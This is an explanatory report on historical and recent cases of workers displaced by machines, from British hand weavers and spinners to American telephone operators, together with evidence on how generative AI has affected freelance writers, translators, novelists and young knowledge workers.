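In the 1837 debate, Poulett Thomson and two other MPs wanted to wait for the report of a Royal Commission, which the Commons had requested that July. Thomas Wakley objected that the report might take three or four years and that weavers would starve in the meantime. Senior, Loyd and colleagues issued their *Instructions from the Central Board of the Hand-Loom Weavers' Inquiry Commission* to their assistants in about 1838. Senior finished the report in 1841, according to History of Information, about four years after the Commons' request. More than 100,000 weavers left the cotton trade between 1831 and 1841.

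The Commission's investigators heard that factories had become healthier than weavers' cottages. One investigator preferred the life of a power-loom weaver, who worked regular hours in a large, airy room, to that of a home weaver, who ate, slept and worked in a single room. He also thought that factory wages gave women more independence. According to *The Industrial Revolution*, the best thing anyone could do for the weavers was to help them leave a dying trade, a job for individuals and charities more than for the government.

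This was sensible advice for young weavers, many of whom had already followed it. But it offered little to older weavers whom no mill would hire, or to families who could not afford to move. The government could have done more, since the agents who found mill jobs for southern farm labourers could also have found them for weavers who lived near the mills.

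## Other occupations that lost work to machines

For most of their decline, Britain's hand weavers still had work, but their pay fell. Women who spun yarn by hand had already lost their work, and American telephone operators later lost theirs almost overnight. Economists who have followed individual workers from job to job in recent decades find much smaller average losses than the weavers' wage figures would suggest.

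### Hand spinners

Before the machines came, spinning was probably the largest source of work in Britain outside farming. In *A Historical Episode of Job-Destroying Technology*, a summary of his 2026 article, Schneider estimates that spinning employed about 700,000 people in 1770, or 8 per cent of the population, nearly all of them women and children. They spun at home and fitted the work around other jobs, doing less at harvest and more in winter.

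Output per spinner then rose more than a hundredfold between 1760 and 1830. Machines took over cotton first, and wool and flax later.

Britain had no unemployment statistics, so Schneider used more than 200 written sources that describe what work women could find. Three of them cover many places. Arthur Young, a writer on farming, toured England around 1770 and found spinning in more than half of the places he described. In 1797 Frederick Eden, who surveyed the condition of the poor, still found only a handful of places where work was scarce or seasonal. But when the Poor Law Commission questioned parishes in 1834, 34 per cent of the 1,563 that replied reported little or irregular work for women, and 14 per cent reported none. Nineteen per cent said work was seasonal, and some of these also called it scarce.

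Young and the Commission covered different sets of places, so part of this change could reflect differences between those places. Schneider therefore compared the places that appear in both surveys. Around 1770 all of them had some work for women, only one had little or irregular work, and more than 40 per cent had spinning. In 1834 none reported spinning, half reported only little or irregular work, and more than a fifth reported that work was seasonal.

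Matching places this way does not rule out other changes between the two dates. *Stranded spinsters* (Humphries and Schneider, 2018) notes that arable farms also needed less labour in this period. The parishes were also answering an inquiry into the causes of poverty, which may have encouraged them to stress the lack of work, but several mentioned the loss of spinning even though the Commission had not asked about it. A more basic limit is that none of these sources counts the unemployed, so a parish with no work for women might have had ten women who wanted it or two hundred.

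In 1851 less than 1 per cent of the population worked in the factory jobs that the new machines had created, and more than half of those workers were men and boys. Schneider concludes that about 7.5 per cent of the population would have had to find other work. Some surely did, but the sources do not show how many.

Factory spinners in the 1790s earned about twice what hand spinners had averaged over the century, but few hand spinners could take the new jobs. Humphries and Schneider explain that the early mills stood beside rivers in a few districts, while hand spinners lived all over Britain, often with husbands or fathers who had other work locally. Mills had few jobs for men, so a family that moved might lose the man's wage. Many mill owners hired pauper orphans instead. Families that had lost their spinning income came to depend on men's wages before those wages could support a family,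 and many turned to parish relief. Parliament investigated the spinners' distress in Lancashire in 1780 but did nothing. A booklet published that year proposed taxing the machines.

Spinners lost their work while weavers mainly lost pay, partly because machines had a larger advantage in spinning than in weaving. The cost of making goods by machine limited what hand workers could earn. Once one mill worker could make as much yarn as a hundred hand spinners, hardly anyone could live on what hand spinning paid. The power looms of the 1820s had a much smaller advantage, so hand weavers could still compete by accepting low pay.

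### Telephone operators

In the early twentieth century, American telephone operators connected each call by plugging a wire into a switchboard. By the early 1920s AT&T, which ran most of the network, was the country's largest employer, and about half its staff were operators. In 1920, about 4 per cent of young, white, American-born working women were operators. Turnover was so high that up to 15 per cent of those born around 1900 may have held the job at some point.

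In 1919 AT&T began installing mechanical switches, which let callers dial for themselves. Preparing an exchange took two or three years, but the changeover took only a few minutes. *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) compares cities that changed over at different times. It covers 2,846 cities with up to 100,000 people, of which 261 had changed over by 1940. Lawrence, Massachusetts, changed over in December 1924, while Lowell, a similar manufacturing town ten miles away, did so in March 1939. Before the changeovers, employment had followed similar trends in cities that switched and cities that had not, so differences that appeared only after a changeover were probably due to it.

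The number of young women working as operators in a city fell by 50 to 80 per cent as soon as it changed over.

Feigenbaum and Gross also traced the women who were already operators. This is hard with census records because most women changed their names when they married, so they used family trees from a genealogy website, whose users had already linked their ancestors' records. They then compared about 27,000 operators with working women of similar age and family circumstances from the same neighbourhoods.

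By the next census, operators whose city had changed over were 8 percentage points less likely to still be operators. Operators elsewhere were more likely than similar women to be working as operators at that census, and the 8 points amount to about a third of that difference. Operators over 25 lost the most, as a changeover made them about 7 points less likely to be working at all. Among operators of all ages who were still working, those from cities that had changed over were in occupations that paid about 5 per cent less, on average, than those from other cities. This measure uses the typical pay of each occupation, so it misses pay cuts for women who stayed in the same occupation.

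Young women who entered the labour market later did much better. After a changeover, operators' share of young women's jobs fell by 1.5 percentage points, while the share in typing and secretarial work rose by 0.5 points and the share in restaurant work by 0.8. Women in their early twenties were more likely to go into offices, and teenagers into restaurants, which paid less. Most of the extra secretarial jobs were in industries that had not previously employed secretaries in that city. Feigenbaum and Gross take this as a sign that employers had found new uses for the available workers.

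They found no fall in young women's overall employment, but this estimate is not very precise. The lost operator jobs amounted to 0.66 per cent of the young women they studied. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the change in total employment runs from a fall of about 0.8 percentage points to a rise of about 0.9, which includes the fall we would expect if none of the lost jobs had been replaced. The growth in office and restaurant jobs is better evidence that most were replaced.

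The adjustment was weaker in manufacturing cities, where most jobs went to men, and employment did fall after changeovers in the cities that the Great Depression initially hit hardest. Hand weavers had also faced a slump and mills that mostly hired the other sex.

As with the weavers, national totals hid much of what was happening to telephone operators. The number working in the telephone industry rose from 135,000 in 1920 to 182,000 in 1930, because people were making more calls and AT&T took until 1978 to convert the whole network. But the share of these operators who were young, white, American-born women fell from 69 per cent in 1920 to 28 per cent in 1940. The occupation was ageing because there were far fewer openings for beginners.

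Unlike a hand weaver, a telephone operator could not keep her work by accepting lower pay, because once the exchange was automated there were no local calls left for her to connect.

### Swedish workers in declining occupations

A changeover at a telephone exchange is unusually abrupt. Edin, Evans and colleagues studied slower declines by following Swedish workers from 1986 to 2013 in *Individual Consequences of Occupational Decline* (2022). They used American government handbooks to identify occupations whose employment had shrunk by at least a quarter since the mid-1980s, and checked that the same occupations had done badly in Sweden. They then compared people who worked in these occupations in 1985 with people in other occupations who were of the same sex, age, education, income and location.

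Over 28 years, workers in the declining occupations earned 2 to 5 per cent less, a loss equal to between half a year's and a year and a half's average earnings. The 2 per cent figure comes from comparing people in similar occupations and industries. Many workers avoided larger losses by moving to other occupations. Unemployment accounted for about a third of the employment they lost, and retraining for just under a tenth.

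The lowest-paid third of workers in each occupation lost 8 to 11 per cent, or two to three years' earnings. Edin and colleagues suggest that less able workers are more likely to lose their jobs and find it harder to get new ones. A simple economic model predicts instead that the best workers lose more. If typists could freely become cashiers, the worst typists would lose little by switching because they earned little from typing, while the best would lose more because many of them would be only average cashiers.

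These losses are relative to workers in other occupations, many of whom probably gained from new technology. Edin and colleagues therefore think 2 to 5 per cent overstates how much the technology hurt the average worker. Sweden also had strong unions and spent heavily on helping displaced workers, though the same researchers found similar but less precise results for the United States.

The weavers' average weekly pay fell by 69 per cent between 1806 and 1830, far more than the losses in the Swedish figures, but the two sources count different people. The weavers' figure covers only those still weaving in each year, so someone who left for a warehouse job in 1825 drops out of it, while the Swedish figures include people even after they changed jobs. The average loss among everyone who was weaving in 1806 could therefore have been smaller than 69 per cent.

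The Swedish method identifies a declining occupation by its falling number of jobs, so it would have missed the hand weavers' worst years, when their pay collapsed while their number was still rising. If AI lowers freelance writers' rates without reducing their number, such a study would not count writing as a declining occupation.

### Workers at firms that automate

Another approach is to study the firms that buy the machines. In *What Happens to Workers at Firms that Automate?*, Bessen, Goos and colleagues (2020) used Dutch company accounts, which list spending on automation services separately. These services include self-service check-outs, warehouse systems and automated customer service. They looked for years in which a firm spent at least three times its usual share of costs on automation. Between 2000 and 2016, 10,422 of 35,567 firms had at least one such year.

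Bessen and colleagues compared workers at firms that had just automated with similar workers at firms that would automate at least five years later. A comparison with firms that did not automate would have been misleading, because firms that automate tend to be growing faster. They included only people who had been with their employer for at least three years.

In the final version of *What happens to workers at firms that automate?* (2025), workers at these firms lost a total of 9 per cent of one year's earnings over five years. The losses were larger for older workers, those with a middle level of education and those at small firms. Spending on computers caused no such losses.

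The 2020 draft put the loss at 10 per cent. The yearly loss grew from about 1 per cent of annual earnings in the year of automation to 3 per cent four years later, as more people left their jobs. Unemployment and other benefits replaced only about 15 per cent of the lost pay. Workers spent about 13 extra days out of work over the five years. The researchers found no clear change in daily pay and attribute the loss mainly to the days out of work. But 13 days is less than 4 per cent of a year, so a fall in daily pay too small for them to detect may also have contributed.

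An average loss of 9 per cent can include very large losses for a few people. If one worker in twenty bore the whole loss, each of those workers would lose almost two years' pay.

### India's hand weavers

By 1901, hand weaving had almost disappeared in Britain. India still had millions of hand weavers, but many others had left the trade. The Koshtis, a weaving community in central India, could not compete with cloth from Manchester, and large numbers had moved away to work as day labourers, according to an 1872 census report quoted in a textbook from NCERT, an Indian educational council.

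Nobody has a reliable yearly count for this period. Nagar (2026), in *Indian deindustrialization revisited*, made new estimates of employment in hand spinning and weaving from 1800 to 1940 by working backwards from the materials that the industry used:

number of weavers = yarn used in a year ÷ yarn that one weaver uses in a year

Suppose handlooms used 300 million pounds of yarn. There were 3 million weavers if each used 100 pounds, and 4 million if each used 75. Estimates of the number of weavers therefore depend heavily on assumptions about how much cloth a weaver could make.

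In his thesis, *Essays in the Economic History of India* (2024), Nagar found that hand weavers became more productive in the early twentieth century, so it took fewer of them to make the same amount of cloth. He also used an economic model to separate the effects of foreign trade from those of technology, and concluded that technology was the main influence on employment. This suggests that keeping British cloth out would not have saved most of the jobs, since mills in India could have used the same machines.

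Low wages are probably one reason so many handlooms survived in India, as they were in Ulster's linen trade until the 1850s. Nagar writes that Indian living standards hardly changed between 1800 and 1980.

Handloom weaving still exists. According to an article from the Indian business school ISB, handlooms employ more than 3.6 million people, and India had 2.6 million weavers in 2020. The true number may be uncertain. NCAER's *Counting Handloom Weavers in India* notes that the national labour survey leaves out people who have lived in a household for less than six months, which means it misses some seasonal migrants.

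In the 2019–20 handloom census, 67 per cent of weavers earned less than 5,000 rupees a month, then about $70, and only 1.2 per cent earned more than 20,000. ISB also reports that buyers now see handloom cloth as a luxury, and that a law meant to protect it from power-loom imitations is poorly enforced. Some weavers may therefore have survived by selling to people who value handmade cloth, but most weavers earn very little.

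### How typical the weavers were

Of these groups, India's hand weavers are the most like Britain's, because they too could keep working by accepting less money, which the spinners and telephone operators mostly could not do. The British weavers were unusual in how far their pay fell while newcomers were still joining the trade. AT&T, by contrast, stopped hiring most of the young women it would once have employed.

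Losses were smallest where displaced people could get other work nearby. This doesn't prove that nearby work limited the losses, because the cases differ in many other ways. Swedish and Dutch workers, for example, also had public benefits, and their occupations shrank more slowly. But the telephone study found a similar pattern within a single country and period. Young women's employment fell after changeovers mainly where other jobs were scarce.

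| Case | Speed | Who lost most | Size of the loss | Was other work growing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British hand weavers | Pay halved by 1820, numbers by about 1840 | Weavers of plain cloth, especially older men | Average weekly pay down 69% from 1806 to 1830 | Yes, but mills hired mostly women and young people |
| British hand spinners | From the 1780s to the 1830s | Women and children, especially in rural areas | Nearly all the work, which had employed about 700,000 | Not enough, and often too far away |
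| US telephone operators | Minutes in a smaller city, about 60 years nationally | Operators over 25 | About 7 points less likely to be working by the next census | Yes, in offices and restaurants |
| Swedish workers in declining occupations | Up to 28 years | The lowest-paid third | 2–5% of earnings over the period; 8–11% for the lowest-paid third | Yes |
| Workers at Dutch firms that automated | Gradual, over five years | Older workers and those at small firms | 9% of one year's earnings over five years | Unclear, but daily pay held up |
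| Indian hand weavers | More than a century, and still under way | Weavers with no better-paid work to go to | No comparable estimate; 67% earned under 5,000 rupees a month in 2019–20 | Slowly for most of the period |

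## Writers and translators since 2022

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and within a few months clients on freelance websites were posting fewer jobs for writers. The writers who still found work earned about as much per job as before. The handloom weavers' decline began instead with a collapse in rates, while there was still plenty of cloth to weave. Translators had already been competing with machines for over a decade, and in China their situation looks more like the weavers'.

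Most of the measurements come from websites such as Upwork, where clients hire people for short remote jobs. According to Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?*, early use of AI may not show up in employment statistics, because ordinary employment contracts are rigid and bundle many tasks together. But a client who no longer needs a freelancer to write product descriptions stops posting the job, so the websites give early evidence on freelance copywriters, bloggers and proofreaders. They are a poor guide to journalists and staff copywriters, whose jobs include interviews, meetings and other work that clients do not buy by the piece.

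### Freelance writing in the first year

Three studies cover the first five to ten months after ChatGPT's release. They are dated, because the models of 2023 were far weaker than those of late 2026. All three compare changes in work that ChatGPT could do with changes in other work over the same period.

Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024), in *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, followed about 79,000 Upwork freelancers from January 2022 to April 2023. After ChatGPT came out, the number of jobs that freelancers offering writing, editing and proofreading got each month fell by 2 per cent, and their monthly earnings fell by 5.2 per cent, both relative to freelancers in less affected occupations.

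The 2 per cent fall in jobs probably understates the loss. In the same data, a writer's chance of starting any new job in a given month fell by 1.2 percentage points, or about a tenth, and writers who did get work took 4.7 per cent fewer jobs. Together these imply about 14 per cent fewer jobs. The 2 per cent was measured on a scale similar to a logarithm, which can include months with no jobs but does not give true percentages when most months have none. The average freelancer in the sample earned only about $200 a month on the site, so for many it was probably a sideline.

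Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2024), in *Who Is AI Replacing?*, studied 1.2 million jobs that clients advertised on a large, unnamed website. They compared posts for writing, software and engineering with posts for data entry, audio and video work. Within eight months, posts for writing had fallen by 30 per cent relative to the comparison group, software by 21 per cent and engineering by 10 per cent. Posts also fell more for the kinds of work that people searched for on Google together with "ChatGPT", which makes it more likely that AI caused the fall. If ChatGPT also took over some data entry, the true effect on writing was larger than 30 per cent.

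Teutloff, Einsiedler and colleagues (2025), in *Winners and losers of generative AI*, divided more than 3 million posts into 116 groups according to the skills that clients asked for. In 12 groups, nearly all of them writing or translation, they judged that a non-expert could do the job with a language model. By September 2023, posts in these groups had fallen by 24 per cent relative to 45 groups where ChatGPT was little help. The size of the fall depended on the kind of text:

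| Kind of work | Change in posts, relative to unaffected work |
|---|---|
| "About us" pages | −59% |
| Property descriptions and other real estate writing | −52% |
| Translation between Western European languages | −23% |
| Blog posts | −20% |
| Fiction, editing, scripts for explainer videos | No clear fall |

Teutloff and colleagues warn that the figures for individual groups are uncertain, partly because some groups were already following a different trend before ChatGPT. The overall fall came mainly from jobs that clients expected to last three weeks or less.

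The two studies of job posts differ on whether writers faced a shrinking market or only missed out on a growing one. Teutloff and colleagues put the actual fall in posts for exposed work at 7 per cent (multiplying their two estimates gives 11). Most of the gap between exposed and other work came from 17 per cent growth in other work on the site. On the site that Demirci and colleagues studied, the average number of weekly writing posts per country fell by about two-fifths, and the comparison group also shrank.

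Some of the growth was in new work. Job posts for building AI chatbots nearly tripled, but few people who wrote "about us" pages for websites could have taken those jobs.

### Whether experience protected anyone

Experienced freelancers did no better than others. Hui and colleagues tested six measures of quality, including past earnings, client ratings and Upwork's "Top Rated" badge, and none predicted smaller losses. Freelancers with higher past earnings seem to have lost slightly more, possibly because they charged more and did not cut their prices much when a cheap substitute arrived.

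The job posts are consistent with this. In Teutloff and colleagues' data, demand for exposed work fell by 17 per cent where clients wanted a novice, 24 per cent where they wanted intermediate experience and 26 per cent where they wanted a veteran. The differences are small enough to be chance, but they give no sign that experience protected freelancers. The type of text did seem to matter, much as harness weavers were protected by the patterned cloth they wove rather than by their years at the loom.

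A follow-up using data to March 2026 suggests that skill has continued to lose value. In *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, Siddiq and Zhang (2026) studied 49,610 Upwork freelancers and 2.26 million contracts. They built a model that predicts how much work freelancers will win from their profile, education, work history, reviews and hourly rate, then measured how much each kind of information contributed to the prediction. In the job categories most exposed to AI, everything except price became about 8 per cent less important to the prediction after ChatGPT's release, relative to a category with no exposure. Price became about 1 per cent more important, and work moved towards cheaper freelancers.

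These changes are small, but they were largest at the end of the period, more than three years after ChatGPT appeared. They cover every kind of work on the site, though writing ranks near the top of the exposure scores that Siddiq and Zhang used. The pattern fits the case of inventory clerks, whose pay fell when computers took over the expert part of their job. If a client expects the same AI-polished article from every writer, the client has little reason to pay extra for one with a good record.

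### Better-paid jobs, but fewer of them

Other evidence sounds more encouraging. *Who is AI replacing?* (Demirci, Hannane and Zhu, 2025), the published version of the job-post study, reports that the remaining writing and coding jobs were more complex and paid more, although more freelancers competed for each one. Creatives Unite's *The more commodified your job, the more likely AI can do it* cites Upwork's own report that contracts worth over $1,000 have increased, while basic copywriting and translation have suffered.

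But average pay per job can mislead, as average cotton wages did after 1830. Suppose clients post ten $50 jobs and ten $500 jobs, an average of $275. If AI takes half of the $50 jobs, the average rises to $350, but the total falls by $250 and nobody earns more. A growing number of large contracts would benefit the people who win them, but Upwork's figures cover the whole site, so they do not show whether writers are among those people.

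Business spending suggests that the market for freelancers has continued to shrink. *Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026) uses records from Ramp, the expense-management company Stevens works for. Between late 2021 and the third quarter of 2025, the share of firms' spending that went to freelance websites fell from 0.66 to 0.14 per cent, while the share that went to OpenAI and Anthropic rose from zero to 2.85 per cent. More than half of the firms that had bought freelance work in spring 2022 bought none in spring 2025.

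Part of that drop would have happened without AI. Stevens included only firms that were already using freelance websites in early 2022, and some of them would have stopped when their projects ended. His figures also include programmers and designers.

Firms that had relied most on freelancers spent about 3 cents more on AI for each dollar they cut from freelance spending. The 3 cents excludes the time employees spent writing prompts and checking the results. As with the $200 article, that time probably cost the firms far more than the model did.

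Freelancers use the same models themselves. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026), a study of freelancers in Bangladesh, describes people who rely on AI for work that their clients could use it to do without them. *From Producing to Validating* (2026) argues that freelancers who come to depend on AI learn less, just as the market is paying less for what they already know. This is plausible, but freelancers also use AI to learn new skills, so AI could increase or reduce how much they learn overall.

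### Translators

Translators faced this kind of competition first. The economists Llanos-Paredes and Frey compared 695 local labour markets in the United States after 2010, when Google released its Translate app. Translator employment did worse in places where people used the app more. Something else, such as immigration, could have affected both, but the result held when they used a statistical technique designed to isolate differences in app use unrelated to demand for translators.

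For most of that period, machine translation slowed the occupation's growth but did not shrink it. FT中文网's *How AI has de-skilled translation*, a 2026 Financial Times column, reports that the number of American translators has fallen markedly over the past five years. Translators' share of all US employment is almost 20 per cent below its peak, and their typical wages have slipped compared with other people's.

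Qiao, Rui and Xiong (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, found that translators on a freelance website lost further work and income after ChatGPT's release, while web developers did more work and earned more. They suggest that each occupation has an inflection point, before which better AI benefits workers by making them more productive, and after which it replaces them. *AI and Jobs* (2023), an earlier draft, reports that freelancers in some kinds of work gained from the first version of ChatGPT and then lost from GPT-4, released only months later. If that is right, an occupation's gains from one model are weak evidence that it will gain from the next.

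Colliander (2026), in *AI översätter en biljon ord i månaden*, reports that Google Translate now handles about a trillion words a month. At 2,500 words a day, that would take 20 million full-time translators, so most of it must be text that nobody would have paid a person to translate. Demand for translation grew hugely as the price fell, as it did for cotton cloth, but machine translation supplied nearly all of the extra output.

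In *AI抢走翻译员“饭碗”？*, the newspaper reporter 樊 (2026) quotes an industry report on translation in China that Peng Tianyang, head of a translation school in Beijing, presented in June. Machines alone now do almost 30 per cent of translation jobs, and in about 40 per cent a person corrects a machine's draft, which the trade calls post-editing. The industry's output fell in 2025, though official statistics leave out the technology companies that sell AI translation. Yet the number of people working in translation, about 6.9 million, was still growing by 0.9 per cent a year.

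Translation rates in China appear to have fallen sharply. *AI翻译冲击下，翻译行业从业者面临生存困境与转型抉择* (2026), an article on the business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), draws on the accounts of four translators. High-end written translation paid 350 to 500 yuan per thousand characters in 2017, and common rates are now 150 to 200 or lower. Agencies have cut rates by 5 to 15 yuan at a time since 2024 and stopped paying for repeated words. Some of the cheapest jobs pay 30 or 40 yuan.

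Cotton weavers also saw their numbers rise and their rates fall before 1820. But four interviews are weak evidence, and the earlier rates were for better work than the later ones. AI was not the only cause either. One of the four interviewees runs a translation company whose income halved in 2020, when the pandemic stopped the meetings it supplied with interpreters. She has since specialised in medical work, where a full day of high-end interpreting pays up to 8,000 yuan.

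A lower rate for post-editing reduces a translator's hourly pay only if they don't work enough faster to make up for it. Suppose a translator gets 200 yuan per thousand characters and translates 500 characters an hour, earning 100 yuan an hour. If post-editing pays half as much per character, the translator has to correct 1,000 characters an hour to earn the same. At 700 characters an hour, pay falls to 70 yuan. According to Colliander, experts warn that the more natural a machine's text sounds, the harder its errors are to find. Better drafts might therefore need fewer corrections but take almost as long to check, while clients who see fluent text expect to pay less.

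The evidence conflicts on who is leaving the trade. Qiao and colleagues found that experienced translators seemed more likely to leave the freelance website than less experienced ones. The Chinese translators said that newcomers had suffered most, because agencies now want people with years of experience and machines do the simple jobs that beginners used to learn on. Both could be true, since an experienced translator who leaves the website may be moving to better clients elsewhere, which a beginner cannot do.

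### Blind tests of AI and human prose

The most a client will pay an unaided writer depends partly on how much better the client thinks the human version is than the AI version. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, had readers compare the two for literary prose. Writers with degrees from leading American creative writing programmes and three AI models each wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 well-known authors, such as Margaret Atwood and Salman Rushdie. Readers saw one human and one AI passage, without knowing which was which, and chose which was better written and which was closer to the author's style.

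The judges were 28 experts, who had the same training as the writers, and 516 general readers with a college education. In the first round, the models worked from instructions and examples. In the second, the researchers gave ChatGPT further training on the complete works of each of 30 authors. The table shows how often readers chose the AI passage. The first-round percentages were calculated from the published odds ratios.

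| Judges and question | Instructions and examples only | After training on the author's works |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, quality | 27% | 58% |
| Experts, style | 29% | 74% |
| General readers, quality | 57% | 70% |
| General readers, style | 51% | 80% |

General readers therefore slightly preferred the AI's writing even before the extra training. Experts preferred the human writing at first, but favoured the AI's after the training. The training also removed most of the patterns that make AI prose recognisable. A leading detection program identified 97 per cent of the AI passages produced before the training, but only 3 per cent of those produced after it.

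Chakrabarty and colleagues attribute the reversal to the loss of these habits, above all clichés. Their analysis only partly supports this. Clichés and similar features accounted for about 16 per cent of the link between how detectable a passage was and how much the experts disliked it, so something else about the first-round passages also put the experts off.

Training a model and generating 100,000 words of raw text cost a median of $81 per author. That was 0.3 per cent of what the human writers would have charged, which implies a fee of about $27,000. The $81 does not include the work a person would still have to do to turn the raw text into a coherent novel.

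The test also put the human writers at a disadvantage, because they had to imitate other authors, which few writers do for a living. The passages were too short to test plot. But the models dated from 2024, and newer ones would probably do better. Even so, a reader who buys the next Atwood novel is paying partly for the name on the cover, which a blind test hides.

### What novelists report

Few novelists earn a living from their novels. The median income of a British author was £7,000 in 2022, and many authors supplement it with other work. According to University of Cambridge's *Half of UK novelists believe AI is likely to replace their work*, published in November 2025, much of that work is freelance copywriting and translation, the kinds of writing where demand has fallen most. AI could therefore make it harder for novelists to support themselves while they write, even if nobody buys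 novels written by AI.

The Cambridge researcher Clementine Collett surveyed 258 published novelists between February and May 2025. Thirty-nine per cent said that AI had already reduced their income, and 85 per cent expected it to in future. Just over half thought AI was likely to replace their work entirely. Collett also asked agents and other people in publishing, and two-thirds of all respondents described romance writers as "extremely threatened".

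Novelists who had lost money to AI had more reason to answer the survey. If they were twice as likely to take part as other novelists, the true share with lost income would be about 24 per cent instead of 39. The novelists also judged for themselves why their income fell, and one who lost a copywriting client may not know whether AI was the reason. Ninety per cent of the sample had traditional publishers, so the survey is weak evidence about self-published authors, who compete most directly with cheap AI books on Amazon.

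The forecasts of replacement are weaker evidence than the reports of lost income, because novelists have no special knowledge of how AI will develop. They do know their readers, and some expected human-written novels to become a luxury product. One small publisher, Bluemoose Books, plans to put an "AI free" stamp on its covers. The novelist Tracy Chevalier was less hopeful and expected readers to buy cheaper AI novels, much as they choose machine-made jumpers over hand-knitted ones.

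### Whether pay, work or numbers fell first

For freelance writers, the amount of work fell first. Among writers in the Upwork data who still got jobs in a given month, the number of jobs fell by 4.7 per cent and income by 5.1 per cent, so pay per job hardly changed. The income estimate is imprecise, but Siddiq and Zhang also found that freelancers' posted hourly rates were fairly stable. Average pay can still fall if clients switch to freelancers who charge less, as they have been doing in exposed categories.

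A copywriter is less likely than a hand weaver to keep work by accepting a lower rate if the client has switched to AI and now needs only a few minutes of an employee's time for each text. Written translation in China seems to have changed more as weaving did, perhaps because agencies can still pay translators a lower rate to correct a machine's draft.

No one knows how many freelance writers have given up. Hui and colleagues could see only profiles that were active in April 2023, and Siddiq and Zhang only those still visible in March 2026, so each study leaves out anyone who had closed an account by then. Neither study includes work that writers found elsewhere, so the data don't show whether a copywriter who left Upwork took a salaried job or went to work in a warehouse.

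The studies also lack reliable figures for hours worked. Suppose a writer's earnings and number of jobs both fall by 14 per cent, but AI halves the time each job takes. The writer then works 57 per cent fewer hours and earns twice as much per hour. Whether the writer is better or worse off depends on finding other paid work for the freed hours.

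## Payroll and hiring data for knowledge workers

Most salaried knowledge workers never appear on freelance websites, so researchers look for displacement among them in payroll records, job adverts and labour-force surveys. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found no widespread loss of jobs to AI in American payroll data up to June 2026. But among 22- to 25-year-olds, employment in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with employment in other jobs. Economists disagree about how much of this gap AI caused.

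### How researchers measure exposure

Payroll records do not show why a job disappeared. Researchers therefore score each occupation's AI exposure, meaning how much of its work AI could do or speed up, and check whether employment has grown more slowly in occupations with high scores.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues mainly use a score that Eloundou, Manning and colleagues published in 2024. It starts from a US government list of the tasks in each occupation. GPT-4, a language model released in 2023, judged whether a language model could at least halve the time each task takes:

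exposure = share of tasks a language model could speed up alone + ½ × share it could speed up only with extra software

Suppose an occupation has ten equally important tasks. If a language model could speed up four of them on its own and another four only with extra software, the second four count half, so the score is 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6.

The score measures what AI could do, whether or not employers use it. It also doesn't distinguish tasks that AI could take over completely from tasks it could only help with. The Anthropic Economic Index separates the two by classifying conversations with Claude, Anthropic's language model, according to whether Claude does the task itself or works on it with the user. The index covers only people who use Claude.

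Payroll records give exact headcounts and pay, but they leave out freelancers and don't cover people after they move to an employer outside the sample. Job adverts show changes in hiring sooner, but employers don't always intend to fill the posts they advertise, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that AI may make this more common. Labour-force surveys cover freelancers and the unemployed, but include too few 22- to 25-year-olds in any one occupation for precise estimates.

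### The gap among young American workers

The 19 per cent figure comes from the records of ADP, a company that runs payroll for American employers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed the same firms each month from January 2021. These firms had between 3.5 million and 5 million full-time employees. The researchers sorted these employees' occupations into five groups by exposure to AI.

Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 per cent in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. Employment in the exposed jobs therefore ended about 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (89 workers rather than 110 for every 100 at the start).

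This comparison can exaggerate the loss, because a graduate who becomes a care worker instead of a junior analyst lowers one figure and raises the other. The shortfall would be 16 per cent if measured against employment at all ages in the sample, which grew by about 6 per cent.

Employment of older workers, aged 35 to 49, grew by about 10 per cent in the two most exposed groups of jobs. Because 22- to 25-year-olds make up less than a tenth of the sample, total employment in the most exposed group still rose by 4 per cent.

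In their earlier paper, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) reported a relative decline of 16 per cent, but that headline figure is not comparable with the new one. It came from comparing jobs within the same firm, which removes anything that affected the whole firm equally, whereas the new figure simply compares growth rates. By the new measure, the gap was 15 per cent in July 2025 and widened by 4 points over the next eleven months.

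The researchers also improved how they matched job titles to occupations, and filled in some of the occupations missing for about 30 per cent of the sample. After these changes, the within-firm estimates still pointed in the same direction but depended more on how they were calculated. This makes it harder to rule out that young people in exposed jobs happened to work for firms that were struggling for other reasons.

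The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people into jobs exposed to AI. Departures fell as well, and among young workers they fell at least as much in the most exposed jobs as in the least exposed. Base pay hardly diverged between more and less exposed jobs, and the starting pay of young recruits showed no clear link with exposure. But base pay excludes bonuses and shares, which matter most in highly paid exposed jobs.

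Data on how people use Claude offer some evidence that AI is involved. Employment growth for 22- to 25-year-olds was about 10 percentage points lower in occupations that scored one standard deviation higher for automation. There was no clear difference for workers over 40. Occupations where people mostly used Claude as a collaborator showed no similar decline among young workers.

### Whether other American data agree

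The sample, drawn from ADP's clients, overrepresents large firms and workers in occupations exposed to AI. It also follows only firms that existed throughout the period, so it misses any young people who went to work for new firms.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked their results against the American Community Survey, a large government survey, for 2022 to 2024. The gap in employment growth between the most and least exposed groups was 2 percentage points in the survey and 13 in the ADP data. But in professional, information and financial services the two sources nearly agreed, with a gap of 21 points in the survey and 23 in the ADP data. Most of the disagreement came from education, health and public administration, and part of it may reflect changes in how the Census Bureau weights the survey. The ADP data may therefore be a better guide to young analysts and programmers than to the whole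 economy, although the survey's 21-point estimate is uncertain and the gap could be anywhere from 7 to 35.

Government employment records show a similar pattern. Tucker (2026), in *You're (not) Hired*, found that employment of 22- to 24-year-olds fell by 12 per cent over ten quarters in the most exposed combinations of industry and state, mainly because employers hired fewer of them. Hiring began to fall immediately after ChatGPT's release. That is surprisingly early if AI was the cause, since few firms could have reorganised their work around a chatbot within months. Some may have hired less, though, because they expected to need fewer people.

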